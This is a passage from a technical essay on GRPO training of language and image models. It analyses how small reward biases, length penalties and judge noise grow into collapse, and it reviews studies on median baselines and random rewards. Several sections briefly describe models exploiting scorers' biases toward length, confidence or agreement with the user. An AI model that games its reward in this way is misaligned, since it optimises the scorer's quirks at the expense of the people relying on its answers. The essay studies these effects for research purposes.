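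A secondary reward can break a tie only if the answers score differently on it. For example, a pass-or-fail format check can't break ties once every answer passes.

### Accuracy traded for brevity

In a group of two, GRPO's preference between answers is lexicographic, meaning that the bonus matters only when both answers are correct or both are wrong. As long as the bonus is below 1, a correct answer always beats a wrong one, so a tiny bonus seems harmless.

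The likeness ends when we look at habits instead of single answers. Suppose the model's usual answers are correct with probability $p$, and a terse habit produces much shorter answers that are correct with probability $s$. A terse answer loses to a usual one only if it is wrong and its rival is right, so

$$P(\text{terse answer wins}) = 1-p\,(1-s)$$

With $p=0.9$ and $s=0.5$, the terse answer wins 55 percent of the time, so training on pairs would favor terse answers even though they are right half the time and longer ones are right 90 percent of the time. A trainer with a strictly lexicographic preference would give up no accuracy for brevity, and maximizing the average reward would justify giving up at most one percentage point.

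Larger groups reduce this effect but don't remove it. The next table shows how accurate terse answers must be before training starts to make them more likely, if the usual answers are correct 90 percent of the time. The figures are for the case where terse answers are still rare, so that one terse answer is compared with usual answers that are about as long as each other.

| Group size | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | any size, mean-centered |
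|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy the terse habit needs | 44% | 51% | 58% | 70% | 89% |

On hard questions, a terse answer can be rewarded without being right. If the usual answers succeed 5 percent of the time, a terse answer that is always wrong wins 95 percent of its comparisons with them. In a group of 16, its expected advantage is about +1.6, because in 46 percent of groups the other 15 answers are also wrong and the terse answer gets the maximum advantage of 3.87.

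A large bonus or penalty can more easily give a correct answer a negative advantage in a larger group. Before any bonus or penalty, the correct answer in a mixed pair scores 0.5 above the mean, but when 15 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one scores only 0.0625 above it. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) points out that a longer than average correct answer can then receive a negative advantage. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example with three correct answers out of six. A length penalty reduces their rewards to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, and the third answer's advantage falls from about 1 to −0.17. If that answer had been paired with a wrong one, its advantage would still have been positive.

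### What happened when trainers penalized length

Length is the most common secondary reward in reasoning models, since long answers cost money to generate. According to *DLER* (2025), trainers generally add a length term to the correctness reward and normalize the sum.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared several such rewards in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics for 1,200 steps with groups of 16, changing only the reward between runs. They tested each version on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

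| Reward | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| Correctness only (at step 1,000) | 88.8% | 4,091 |
| Length penalty of up to 0.3 on every answer | 68.0% | 561 |
| Brevity bonus of up to 0.3 for correct answers, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| The same, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| The same, with a length term of up to 0.01 on wrong answers | 65.8% | 901 |

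The model in the third row shortened its answers by 90 percent and lost about 21 points of accuracy. The pattern across methods is more convincing than any single run. Lee and colleagues report that all eight methods with a continuous length term on wrong answers collapsed in this way, compared with one of the six others.

One run can't establish the paper's stronger conclusion from the last row, that even a weight of 0.01 on wrong answers is enough to cause collapse. The second run without a term for wrong answers followed nearly the same course, with 67.8 percent accuracy at step 800 against 65.4 percent. The printed reward formula also gives longer wrong answers more reward, while the explanation of the collapse depends on shorter ones getting more.

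Normalization keeps the advantages from shrinking as the wrong answers approach the same length, so the pressure to be shorter remains just as strong when the answers are already short and nearly equal in length. The paper explains the collapse with a stronger claim, that the advantages grow without limit as the lengths converge. They cannot, because no advantage in a group of 16 can exceed 3.87, and the paper's own formula gives exactly 1 for a pair.

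Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, show algebraically what this means for tuning. They penalize only the part of the reasoning that comes after the model has settled on an answer, which is mostly repeated checking. If that part has length $L$, a correct answer earns $1-\beta L$. In a group of correct answers, with a negligible constant in the denominator, the advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{-\beta\,(L_i-\operatorname{mean}(L))}{\beta\,\operatorname{std}(L)}=-\frac{L_i-\operatorname{mean}(L)}{\operatorname{std}(L)}$$

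The coefficient $\beta$ cancels, so adjusting it changes nothing in these groups. It still mattered in their GRPO runs, which used groups of eight. A coefficient of 0.0002 gave 4.0 percent higher accuracy than 0.0005, with a slightly smaller reduction in length. The redundant part averaged about 1,400 tokens, so the penalty removed 0.28 of a correct answer's reward at the lower coefficient and 0.70 at the higher one, enough to affect groups that mix right and wrong answers.

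*GDPO* offers similar evidence. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with groups of 16, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. With GRPO, the share of answers over the limit on the AIME competition fell from 85.6 to 2.1 percent, while accuracy fell from 55.4 to 50.2 percent. Reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share over the limit by less than half a percentage point.

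Cancellation in tied groups can explain at most part of this insensitivity to the weights, because the paper's own method applies them after normalization, where they don't cancel, and was only slightly more sensitive to them. Liu and colleagues think a model maximizes whichever reward is easier to earn, almost regardless of the weights, and keeping an answer short is easier than solving an olympiad problem.

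### A scorer's slight taste

Reward models usually give two answers different scores even when a person would see no difference in quality. Suppose the model scores confident answers 0.01 higher than equally good cautious ones. If nothing else separates the answers in a pair, the confident one wins every time. A slight bias toward longer answers, or toward answers that agree with the user, has the same effect.

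Usually something else does separate them. Let $b$ be the scorer's bias toward a feature and $s$ the standard deviation of scores from all other causes, including real quality. If those causes follow a bell curve, the feature's preference gap in a pair is

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{b}{\sqrt2\,s}\right)-1$$

A bias of 0.01 gives a gap of about 0.06 when other causes spread scores by 0.1, and about 0.52 when they spread scores by 0.01. Tiny biases are therefore most dangerous when the answers are nearly equal or the scorer can't tell them apart. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) notes in its review of earlier studies that judges tend to avoid the ends of the scale. This makes near-ties more common. *Expand and Prune* (2025) finds that the rewards for images from one prompt also cluster near their mean.

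Random error also enters $s$ and makes the bias harder to see in any single contest. Over many contests, the error averages out because it favors no feature, but the bias remains because it always pushes in the same direction.

To test LLM judges, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, made 55 versions of each of 60 travel plans for parties of two to eight people, changing the order, formatting or wording but keeping the content. One judge, Gemini-3-Flash, always gave an identical text the same score, but its scores for different versions of the same plan had a standard deviation of up to about 1.3 points on a ten-point scale. Scoring the same text repeatedly can't average out this variation, and a model in training can learn whichever presentation scores higher. Zheng and colleagues warn that such shifts can reverse which answers GRPO reinforces.

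*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes a familiar bias toward length, in which judges give wordy answers higher scores regardless of quality, and warns that models trained on those scores may learn to exploit it. Other biases mainly penalize. In tests of seven judges, *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) found that unfavorable surface cues lowered scores much more than favorable ones raised them, so a model trained on such scores would mainly learn to avoid the unfavorable cues.

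That study could not reliably detect a difference of less than 0.15 points between two average shifts, even with 500 questions per measurement. A training run makes many more comparisons and can respond to a smaller bias. But when a judge gives whole-number scores, an average shift of 0.1 may mean that the score changes by one point in a tenth of cases. That judge would then break about a tenth of exact ties in favor of the feature, whereas a reward model with continuous scores could break them all that way.

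### Images that grew darker

*Pref-GRPO* documents the effect of near-equal scores on an image generator. The researchers trained FLUX.1-dev, an open model, on 5,000 prompts with eight images per prompt. With the reward model HPSv2, scores kept rising while the images became oversaturated, and quality collapsed around step 160. With another reward model, UnifiedReward, the images became unnaturally dark. HPSv2 gave closer scores within each group and failed sooner, as we would expect if training magnifies small score differences, although the two reward models may differ in other ways.

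To find the cause, the researchers kept the UnifiedReward scores but replaced each image's score with its win rate, the share of the seven other images it beat. They also tried a different scorer, which compares two images directly. The results on their own benchmark of 600 prompts were:

| Training reward | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.3 |
| HPSv2 score | 58.8 |
| UnifiedReward score | 63.6 |
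| Win rate from UnifiedReward scores | 64.3 |
| Win rate from direct comparisons | 69.5 |
| The same, with 10% of comparisons reversed at random | 67.9 |

Switching to win rates made the darkening much less severe, and the researchers conclude that relative comparison itself stabilizes training. But the scorer seems to matter more. Of the 5.8 points between the third and fifth rows, 0.7 came with the switch to win rates and 5.1 with the scorer that compares images directly.

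Their explanation also has a gap. Win rates magnify tiny differences too, because they spread near-equal scores over the whole range from 0 to 1. They do remove the extra weight of an outlier, such as one image that scores slightly above seven nearly equal ones, but a group of two has no outlier. The better image has a win rate of 1 and the worse one 0, which gives the usual advantages of +1 and −1, so trainers who use pairs gain nothing by converting scores to win rates.

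The last row distinguishes random error from consistent bias. Randomly reversing one comparison in ten lowered the score by only about 1.5 points, while using the unaltered HPSv2 scores left the model with a lower score than it started with.

### Changing the advantage formula

Several changes to GRPO can keep a small preference from having a large effect. The table shows the size of the advantages in a pair of answers when one gets a brevity bonus of 0.01 and the other gets none.

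| Method | Both correct | Both wrong | One right, one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No division by the standard deviation | 0.005 | 0.005 | about 0.5 |
| Standard deviation no lower than 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Differences under 0.02 count as ties | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Separate normalization, brevity then weighted by 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | about 1 |
| Training only on groups mixed in correctness | 0 | 0 | 1 |
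| Bonus only for correct answers | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Dropping the division is the simplest change. *Controllable Exploration in Hybrid-Policy RLVR for Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2026) shows that with mean-centering alone, a bonus of at most $\varepsilon$ can shift an advantage by no more than $2\varepsilon$. However, the model may then not learn a secondary reward that the trainer wants, as happened with the format reward in the *GDPO* experiment with software tools. In the final test, 76 percent of answers had the right format after ordinary GRPO training, compared with none when the division was dropped. A larger weight on format might have solved the problem.

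The protection also weakens once the model gets nearly everything right. Fontana and colleagues showed that the overall scale of the rewards has little effect on AdamW's updates when there is no KL penalty. While a batch contains many differences in correctness, the brevity term is small by comparison. When those differences become rare, the optimizer scales up the smaller updates that remain, so brevity regains much of its influence on training.

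A floor on the standard deviation keeps GRPO's scaling for groups with a substantial spread and shrinks the updates from the rest. *RAGEN-2* (2026) supports this with the argument that, for a fixed amount of reward noise, the minimum noise in a normalized update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so halving their standard deviation quadruples that minimum. The floor works well for a checker with a small bonus, where the trainer knows that a difference of 0.01 is minor. It works less well for a reward model that gives closely spaced scores, because real differences in quality may be just as small as the biases, and the floor reduces the effect of both.

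Treating near-ties as ties raises the same difficulty, since someone has to choose the threshold. To judge which advantages to trust, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calculates how far the reward model's parameters would have to shift before an answer's advantage changed sign. This distance has an exact formula for mean-centered advantages, but GRPO's division allows only an approximation that takes more computation. The measure identifies preferences that a small parameter shift would reverse, but it can miss errors that are stable under such shifts.

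*GDPO* normalizes each reward separately within the group, adds the results and then rescales the whole batch. To keep a small bonus small, the trainer has to apply its weight after normalization, as in the paper's formula. The bonus then works as intended in tied groups too. If the trainer applies the weight first, normalization restores the bonus to full size in every group, including those with both right and wrong answers. A short wrong answer and a long correct one would then each get $+1-1=0$. With four rollouts and equal weights, GDPO reached 81 percent correct formatting and 32.8 percent average accuracy, compared with 76 and 30.2 percent for GRPO.

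Chang and colleagues used *DAPO* to train only on groups that contain both right and wrong answers. This filter has to check correctness rather than total reward, because total rewards almost never tie when there is a length penalty. In larger mixed groups, the penalty can still rank the correct answers. A mixed pair has only one correct answer, which wins whatever its length, so the filter makes a small length penalty useless for pairs. At a success rate of 90 percent, the filter also discards 82 percent of the pairs.

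### Paying the bonus only for correct answers

If wrong answers can't earn the bonus, a pair of wrong answers ties again and provides no training signal. On a question that the usual answers solve 5 percent of the time, the terse and always wrong answer then ties in the 95 percent of pairs it used to win, and loses the other 5 percent.

Restricting the bonus to correct answers hardly helps on easy questions, because most ties there are between correct answers. If the usual answers are right 90 percent of the time, training with groups of two still reinforces terse answers when their accuracy exceeds 47 percent, compared with 44 percent when every answer can earn the bonus. Lee and colleagues' two runs with a correct-only bonus are consistent with partial protection, since one stayed near its original accuracy and the other collapsed. Their proposed alternative also starts with a small bonus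 and reduces it when accuracy drops. It finished at 88.4 percent accuracy with 2,134 tokens per answer, though they tested it on only one size of model.

Liu and colleagues got more encouraging results from the same restriction. When they gave the length reward only for correct answers, AIME accuracy rose from 50.2 to 53.3 percent with GRPO and from 53.1 to 57.7 percent with separate normalization. The share of answers over the length limit also rose, to 29.2 percent with GRPO and 12.3 percent with separate normalization. Lowering the weight on the length reward now steadily increased the number of long answers, as a trainer would expect. The length reward depended only on whether an answer stayed under 4,000 tokens, so two correct answers under that limit still tied and the model gained nothing by shortening them further.

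### Biases that only a better scorer removes

For open-ended requests, no checker can identify the correct answers, so the trainer can't restrict a bonus to them. The preference for length or confidence is part of the score, so normalizing reward components separately can't isolate it. Not dividing by the standard deviation, or setting a floor on it, weakens the bias when scores are close but doesn't change its direction.

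Some biases come from the way the trainer uses the judge. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that changing only the order of the options in a scoring rubric changed the top-ranked answer for 15 to 41 percent of prompts. Using the same order throughout training can therefore bias the scores consistently. The paper's remedy is to score each answer under several orders, so that every score appears equally often in each position.

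Averaging several judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study in which panels of smaller judges from different companies reduced bias. It also cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different providers. A panel of such models would share a small preference and apply it to every tie.

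## Noise: when a better answer is pushed down

Random noise pushes training in both directions, unlike a scorer's consistent preferences, but in any one group it can discourage a good answer. This can happen because the group includes a better answer or because the scorer misjudges the good one. Sampling more answers per group helps with the first problem but not the second.

### A good answer meets a better one

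Suppose the rewards are accurate and never tie, and their mean equals their median. Let $u$ be the share of the model's answers that a given answer beats, so in a group of two it loses with probability $1-u$. Among answers above the model's average, $u$ is spread evenly between one half and 1, and their average chance of losing is

$$2\int_{1/2}^{1}(1-u)\,du=\frac14$$

By symmetry, answers below the average win a quarter of their contests. One answer in four therefore has its sign reversed, so an answer better than the model's average loses probability or a worse one gains it.

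Most of these reversals affect answers near the median. An answer that beats 55 percent of its rivals loses 45 percent of the time, while one that beats 95 percent loses only 5 percent of the time. Repeated sampling corrects the reversals, because the expected advantage $2u-1$ is positive for every answer above the median. Even when a reversal occurs, the two answers in the pair are ranked correctly, since the good answer lost to a better one.

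If the mean and the median differ, some reversals never average out. In the earlier example, the steady essay scored 0.6, below the model's average of 0.65, yet training on pairs favored it. Mean-centered advantages don't have this problem, because on average they follow expected reward at any group size.

With accurate binary rewards, reversals can't happen, because a correct answer's reward of 1 is never below the group mean and a wrong answer's reward of 0 is never above it. If every answer in the group gets the same reward, the advantages are all zero, but any nonzero advantage has the right sign.

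### The scorer makes a mistake

Suppose one answer is truly better than another by $d$, and the scorer adds an independent, bell-shaped error with standard deviation $s$ to each reward. By Thurstone's formula, the better answer then wins with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{s\sqrt2}\right)$$

For $s=0.1$ this gives:

| True gap | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer wins | 55.6% | 76.0% | 92.1% | 99.98% |
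| Its expected advantage in a pair | +0.11 | +0.52 | +0.84 | +1.00 |

Without noise, every column would show +1. Noise restores some information about the size of the gap, because the better answer loses more often when its lead is small.

Small gaps take many pairs to detect. After $n$ pairs with a true gap of 0.02, the summed advantage averages $0.11\,n$, with a random spread of about $\sqrt n$. The two are equal at about 80 pairs. With mean-centered advantages, about 50 pairs would be enough, because they also use the size of each observed gap. The sign test in statistics loses information in the same way, because it counts wins and ignores margins.

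A checker that gives binary rewards makes mistakes of a different form. Suppose it accepts a wrong answer with probability $a$ and rejects a right one with probability $b$, regardless of what the answer contains. A behavior with success rate $p_y$ then passes with probability $a+(1-a-b)\,p_y$, and in a pair its expected advantage is

$$J\,(p_y-p),\qquad J=1-a-b$$

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes this scaling by $J$ for mean-centered advantages. The scaling also holds for GRPO with pairs, where dividing by the standard deviation only changes a constant. In one study the survey cites, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of right answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones, so $J$ is about 0.90. A language model used as the checker accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of right ones, which halves the signal.

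Checker errors also create reward differences between answers that should have tied. If a model solves a question 95 percent of the time, and the checker marks 10 percent of right answers wrong and 10 percent of wrong answers right, about 24 percent of pairs appear to contain one right and one wrong answer. Only a third of those really do. In the rest, the checker randomly rewards one of two right answers or, occasionally, one of two wrong ones.

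This may explain a contrast in the survey. In one study, the best validation reward stayed within 2 points of the run without errors when the rewards of up to 15 percent of whole groups were reversed. Reversing 10 percent of individual rewards lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. If all the rewards in a silent group flip together, the group stays silent. If each flips independently with a 10 percent chance, 57 percent of all-correct groups of eight become mixed, and if only one answer in such a group is marked wrong, it gets the full penalty of −2.65.

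Models vary widely in how much random error they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B, trained with PPO, reached 72.0 percent on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40 percent of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9 percent without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent were reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning.

### How group size changes the two kinds of reversal

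Zheng and colleagues derive how often judge error leaves the sign correct in a group of any size. For an answer whose true reward lies one standard deviation from the group's true mean, the probability is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{SNR}}}{\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right)$$

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the variance of the group's true rewards divided by the variance of the judge's error. For two answers with a true gap $d$, the standard deviation is $d/2$, and the expression reduces to the pair formula above. In a group of eight, an SNR of 1 gives the right sign 86 percent of the time and an SNR of 4 gives it 98 percent of the time.

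For bell-shaped rewards, judge error reverses an answer's sign relative to the group's true mean with probability $\arctan(s/\sigma)/\pi$ at every group size, where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards over all the model's answers. At a fixed SNR the formula favors small groups, with 92 percent for a pair and 86 percent for a group of eight, but small groups also contain less spread on average, by the same factor of $1-1/G$, and the two effects cancel exactly.

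Group size matters once we measure against the model's average instead, because the luck of the draw then counts too. The chance of a reversal becomes

$$\frac1\pi\arccos\!\left(\sqrt{1-\tfrac1G}\;\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2}}\right)$$

| Group size | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge error | 25% | 17% | 12% | 8% | 0% |
| Error half as large as the true spread | 28% | 22% | 18% | 17% | 15% |
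| Error as large as the true spread | 33% | 29% | 27% | 26% | 25% |

With a poor judge, moving from pairs to groups of 16 removes less than a quarter of the reversals.

Zheng and colleagues warn that real judges do worse than their formula predicts, partly because the errors are correlated within a group. The effect depends on the kind of correlation, because an error that raises every score in the group equally disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean. Their other reasons are more convincing, namely that judges have consistent biases and that most answers lie within one standard deviation of the mean.

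In their measurements, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored identical travel plans five times each at a sampling temperature of zero, and for one class of plans the scores still had a variance of 1.77, a standard deviation of 1.3 points on a ten-point scale. If errors of that size were independent, a plan that is truly one point better than another would outscore it only 70 percent of the time. Averaging four scores for each plan would raise that to 86 percent.

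### MC-GRPO and the median baseline

*MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) argues that sign reversals cause much of the accuracy loss in small groups. To measure them, Kim sampled 128 rollouts for each of 250 prompts and recorded whether each rollout scored above or below the mean of all 128. Kim then drew 20 random subsets of two, four and eight rollouts per prompt and counted how often a rollout fell on the other side of its subset's mean. In all three combinations of model and test, this happened more often in subsets of two and four than in subsets of eight.

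The count probably includes more than reversals. On MATH-500, Kim's accuracy reward is 2 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and two-valued rewards can't produce a reversal. Unless a format reward was also present, the disagreements there must come from silent subsets, where the advantage is zero although the reference sign is positive or negative. Reversals are possible on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because an answer with the right number in a different form earns partial credit and so gets a negative advantage when paired with an exact match.

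Next, Kim tested whether reversals do harm. While training Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K in groups of eight, Kim flipped the signs of a random fraction of the advantages in each group. Accuracy fell steadily as that fraction grew, and was about 4 percent lower when 5 percent of the signs were flipped.

That experiment shows that random flips are harmful, but they differ from the reversals in small groups. An injected flip is as likely to hit the best answer in a group as a middling one. Suppose one of eight answers is correct. Its advantage is +2.65, and flipping it to −2.65 makes the update discourage all eight answers. Reversals in small groups mostly affect answers near the average, and a better answer in the same group gains probability.

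Under mean-centering, injected sign flips and the natural reversals in small groups both average out to the right direction, but injected flips also weaken the signal. Flipping a fraction $\rho$ of the signs multiplies every expected advantage by $1-2\rho$, a loss of 10 percent at $\rho=0.05$. Drawing a small group only shrinks the expected advantage by the constant factor $1-1/G$. We therefore can't use injected flips to measure how much natural reversals reduce accuracy.

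Kim's remedy is to replace the mean with the median. For a nominal group size of $G$, the trainer samples $G+1$ rollouts and computes

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{median}(r)}{\operatorname{MAD}(r)+\varepsilon}$$

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the rewards from their own median. The middle rollout has an advantage of zero, so the trainer leaves it out of the update.

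With three rollouts, the MAD is the smaller of the gaps between the middle reward and the other two. Rewards of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.60 give advantages of −1, 0 and +9, whereas GRPO gives −0.82, −0.59 and +1.41. Using the median as the baseline keeps an outlier from moving it, but dividing by the MAD removes GRPO's ceiling on the outlier's own advantage.

The formula fails when more than half the rewards are equal, because the MAD is then zero. If the rewards are 0, 0 and 2, for example, the median is 0 and the distances from it are 0, 0 and 2, whose median is also 0. Only the small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero, and with $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$ the correct answer would get an advantage of 20,000. With two-valued rewards and an odd number of rollouts, this happens in every mixed group, because more than half the answers share the median reward. AdamW can compensate for a huge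 advantage that all groups share, but groups with a nonzero MAD, and any KL penalty, would then have almost no influence.

In such groups, every answer with the majority reward also gets zero advantage, so only the minority answers affect training. With three rollouts, the average update on a question with success rate $p$ is proportional to $\big(p^2+(1-p)^2\big)\nabla p$. This update points in the right direction, but it gives a question the model almost never solves twice the weight of one it solves half the time, whereas an ordinary group of two or three weights them equally. The median baseline therefore also changes how much the model learns from each question, which could account for part of any gain.

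Kim compared the two methods on five models, the first two trained and tested on GSM8K and the others on MATH problems:

| Model | GRPO, $G=2$ | Median, $G=2$ | GRPO, $G=8$ | Median, $G=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 78.9% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 84.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 76.6% | 77.9% | 79.0% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 65.0% | 68.6% | 70.0% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.8% | 81.9% | 80.2% | 82.8% |
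| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.2% | 76.8% | 75.8% | 77.0% |

The median version did better in every row at $G=2$. The abstract's claim that it brings $G=2$ within 1 percent of $G=8$ is slightly overstated, because the gap between the two median columns exceeds one point for three of the five models.

Kim also applied the median to Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the spread of rewards, and accuracy at $G=2$ rose by 3.2 to 6.2 points. The gains therefore don't depend on dividing by a MAD of zero.

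Kim also checked whether the extra rollout alone explains the gain. On Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary GRPO with three rollouts, which dropped the one with the smallest advantage, reached 79.7 percent, compared with 83.5 percent for the median version. But the paper lists the 83.5 percent run with three rollouts in one table and four in another, and if it used four, the control had one too few.

The evidence that the median baseline helps on these tasks is stronger than the evidence that it helps by preventing reversals. Kim acknowledges that the tests cover only mathematics with nearly binary rewards. Experiments with learned reward models would test the explanation more directly, because graded scores produce true reversals far more often.

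### Training on coin flips

If the reward contains no information, every behavior wins as often as it loses, so its expected advantage is zero at any group size. When the rewards are coin flips, both answers get the same reward in half of all pairs, and their advantages are zero. For these rewards, a formula in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an average advantage size of 0.50 for pairs, 0.93 for groups of eight and 0.97 for groups of 16. Random graded scores make pairs noisier than coin flips do, because ties disappear and every advantage is +1 or −1.

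*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that GRPO with coin-flip rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, from 49.4 percent, although we would expect such training to produce aimless drift. Correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse with coin-flip rewards.

Before training, the Qwen model wrote Python code in 65 percent of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent or less for answers without code. During training on random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to as much as 95.6 percent.

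Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping favored what the model already did often. With the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2, clipping can never stop a token with probability 0.85 from rising, because 1.2 times 0.85 is more than 1, but it can stop it from falling below 0.68. A token with probability 0.02 stops gaining at 0.024. Random pushes in both directions can therefore make common tokens more common. When the researchers disabled clipping, the reliable gain disappeared and results varied greatly between random seeds. They left the exact mechanism open in their first version, but named clipping as the explanation in the revised abstract of February 2026.

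Chen and colleagues disagree. In their runs with groups of 16, the same Qwen model often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the objective was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. The experiments are stronger evidence than the ratio, because the larger part is mostly noise that cancels over many steps, while a small consistent effect can accumulate.

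Their explanation is that random rewards do less damage to strong models. They define damage as the advantage that correct answers lose when coin flips replace the true rewards. For $n$ correct answers in a group of $G$, the damage averages $n(G-n)/G$. This equals the total mean-centered advantage the correct answers would have received from the true rewards, so coin flips remove all of the signal on average, whether the model is strong or weak. The formula can explain why strong models fluctuate less but not why they improve.

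Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems in training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, reconstructed the rest for 54.6 percent of them. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8 percent. On new problems, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

The starting score is also disputed. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticized the baselines in this and similar papers, and *Spurious Rewards*, a Graphcore Research commentary on the work, gives the competing figures as 49.4 and 64.3 percent. With the higher baseline, the gain from random rewards would shrink from 21.4 points to about 6.5. Shao and colleagues themselves found that adding irrelevant placeholder text to the prompt could raise the model's score.

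Memorized test questions can't fully explain the gains from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained saved versions of OLMo-2 on newly generated arithmetic problems. One version, from early in the second stage of its original training, gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards over eight runs. Four of those runs produced most of the gain, rising from 13.5 percent to between 59.0 and 77.5 percent. Across twelve versions from that stage, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 in only three.

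Mao and colleagues also trained two versions of the model on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the answers, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average over 16 runs and the later one gained 13.7. The difference must come from what each model had already learned. In another test, they replaced the questions with random tokens. The best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent if the prompt kept its instruction to solve a math problem, but no run passed 23 percent without that instruction.

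These results are consistent with a random walk that sometimes strengthens a useful habit the model already has, such as writing a solution in the requested format. Picking the best run afterwards makes the effect look more reliable than it is, and it requires the correct answers, which training did not use.

The same caution applies to *MC-GRPO*, because four of its five models are Qwen models. Llama, the fifth, gained the least from the median baseline at $G=2$, improving by 1.4 points compared with 3.1 to 4.6 for the others. Running both baselines on coin-flip rewards would show how much of the improvement depends on an informative reward.

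## How slight preferences grow over training

Each response is compared with other responses sampled from the current model, so a behavior that wins slightly more often than it loses keeps becoming more common until it displaces the others or something stops it.

### From one update to many

Suppose a model answers either confidently or cautiously, and a confident answer beats a cautious one 51 percent of the time, with no ties. The preference gap is $\gamma=0.51-0.49=0.02$. If a share $x$ of the model's answers are confident, a confident answer in a group of two is paired with a cautious one with probability $1-x$. Its expected advantage is $\gamma(1-x)$, and a cautious answer's is $-\gamma x$. The difference is $\gamma$ for any $x$.

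An idealized update multiplies each behavior's probability by an exponential of its expected advantage $A(y)$ and rescales the results to sum to one:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{\eta A(y)}\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \log\frac{x_{\text{new}}}{1-x_{\text{new}}}=\log\frac{x}{1-x}+\eta\gamma$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The log-odds of a confident answer rise by the same amount at every step. A rule of this form, with the reward in place of $A(y)$, is the exact solution to maximizing reward while staying close to the current model. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, show that REINFORCE with the group mean as its baseline takes one gradient step toward that solution, then repeats from the new model.

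In the next table, one unit of time is $1/\eta$ steps, so a behavior that always wins gains one unit of log-odds per unit of time.

| Win rate | Preference gap | Time from 50% to 99% of answers | Time from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.02 | 230 | 460 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 23 | 46 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 4.6 | 9.2 |

A weak preference takes longer to grow but ends in the same place. Mean-centered training tends to do the same, at a speed that depends on the difference in scores. If a scorer always rates confident answers 0.01 higher and they don't otherwise differ from the rest, GRPO with groups of two takes 4.6 units of training to raise the share of confident answers from 50 to 99 percent, while mean-centered training with groups of two takes about 920.

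An ordinary softmax policy moves less evenly. It has one adjustable number per behavior, and the trainer changes that number only when the behavior turns up in a sample, so the push is multiplied by the behavior's own probability. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, write this as

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

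where $p$ is a behavior's probability and $a$ its advantage. With two behaviors the right-hand side is $2\gamma x(1-x)$. That is half of $\gamma$ at an even split but only about a fiftieth of it when one behavior makes up 1 percent of answers. A rare habit therefore spreads slowly at first, and the last traces of a losing one linger.

A language model fits neither picture exactly. Its behaviors share parameters, so rewarding confidence on one prompt can spread it to others. The gap between confident and cautious answers may also change during training. If the remaining cautious answers are on prompts that warrant caution, they may start to score higher than confident ones, which would keep confidence from becoming universal.

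### Where a KL penalty stops the growth

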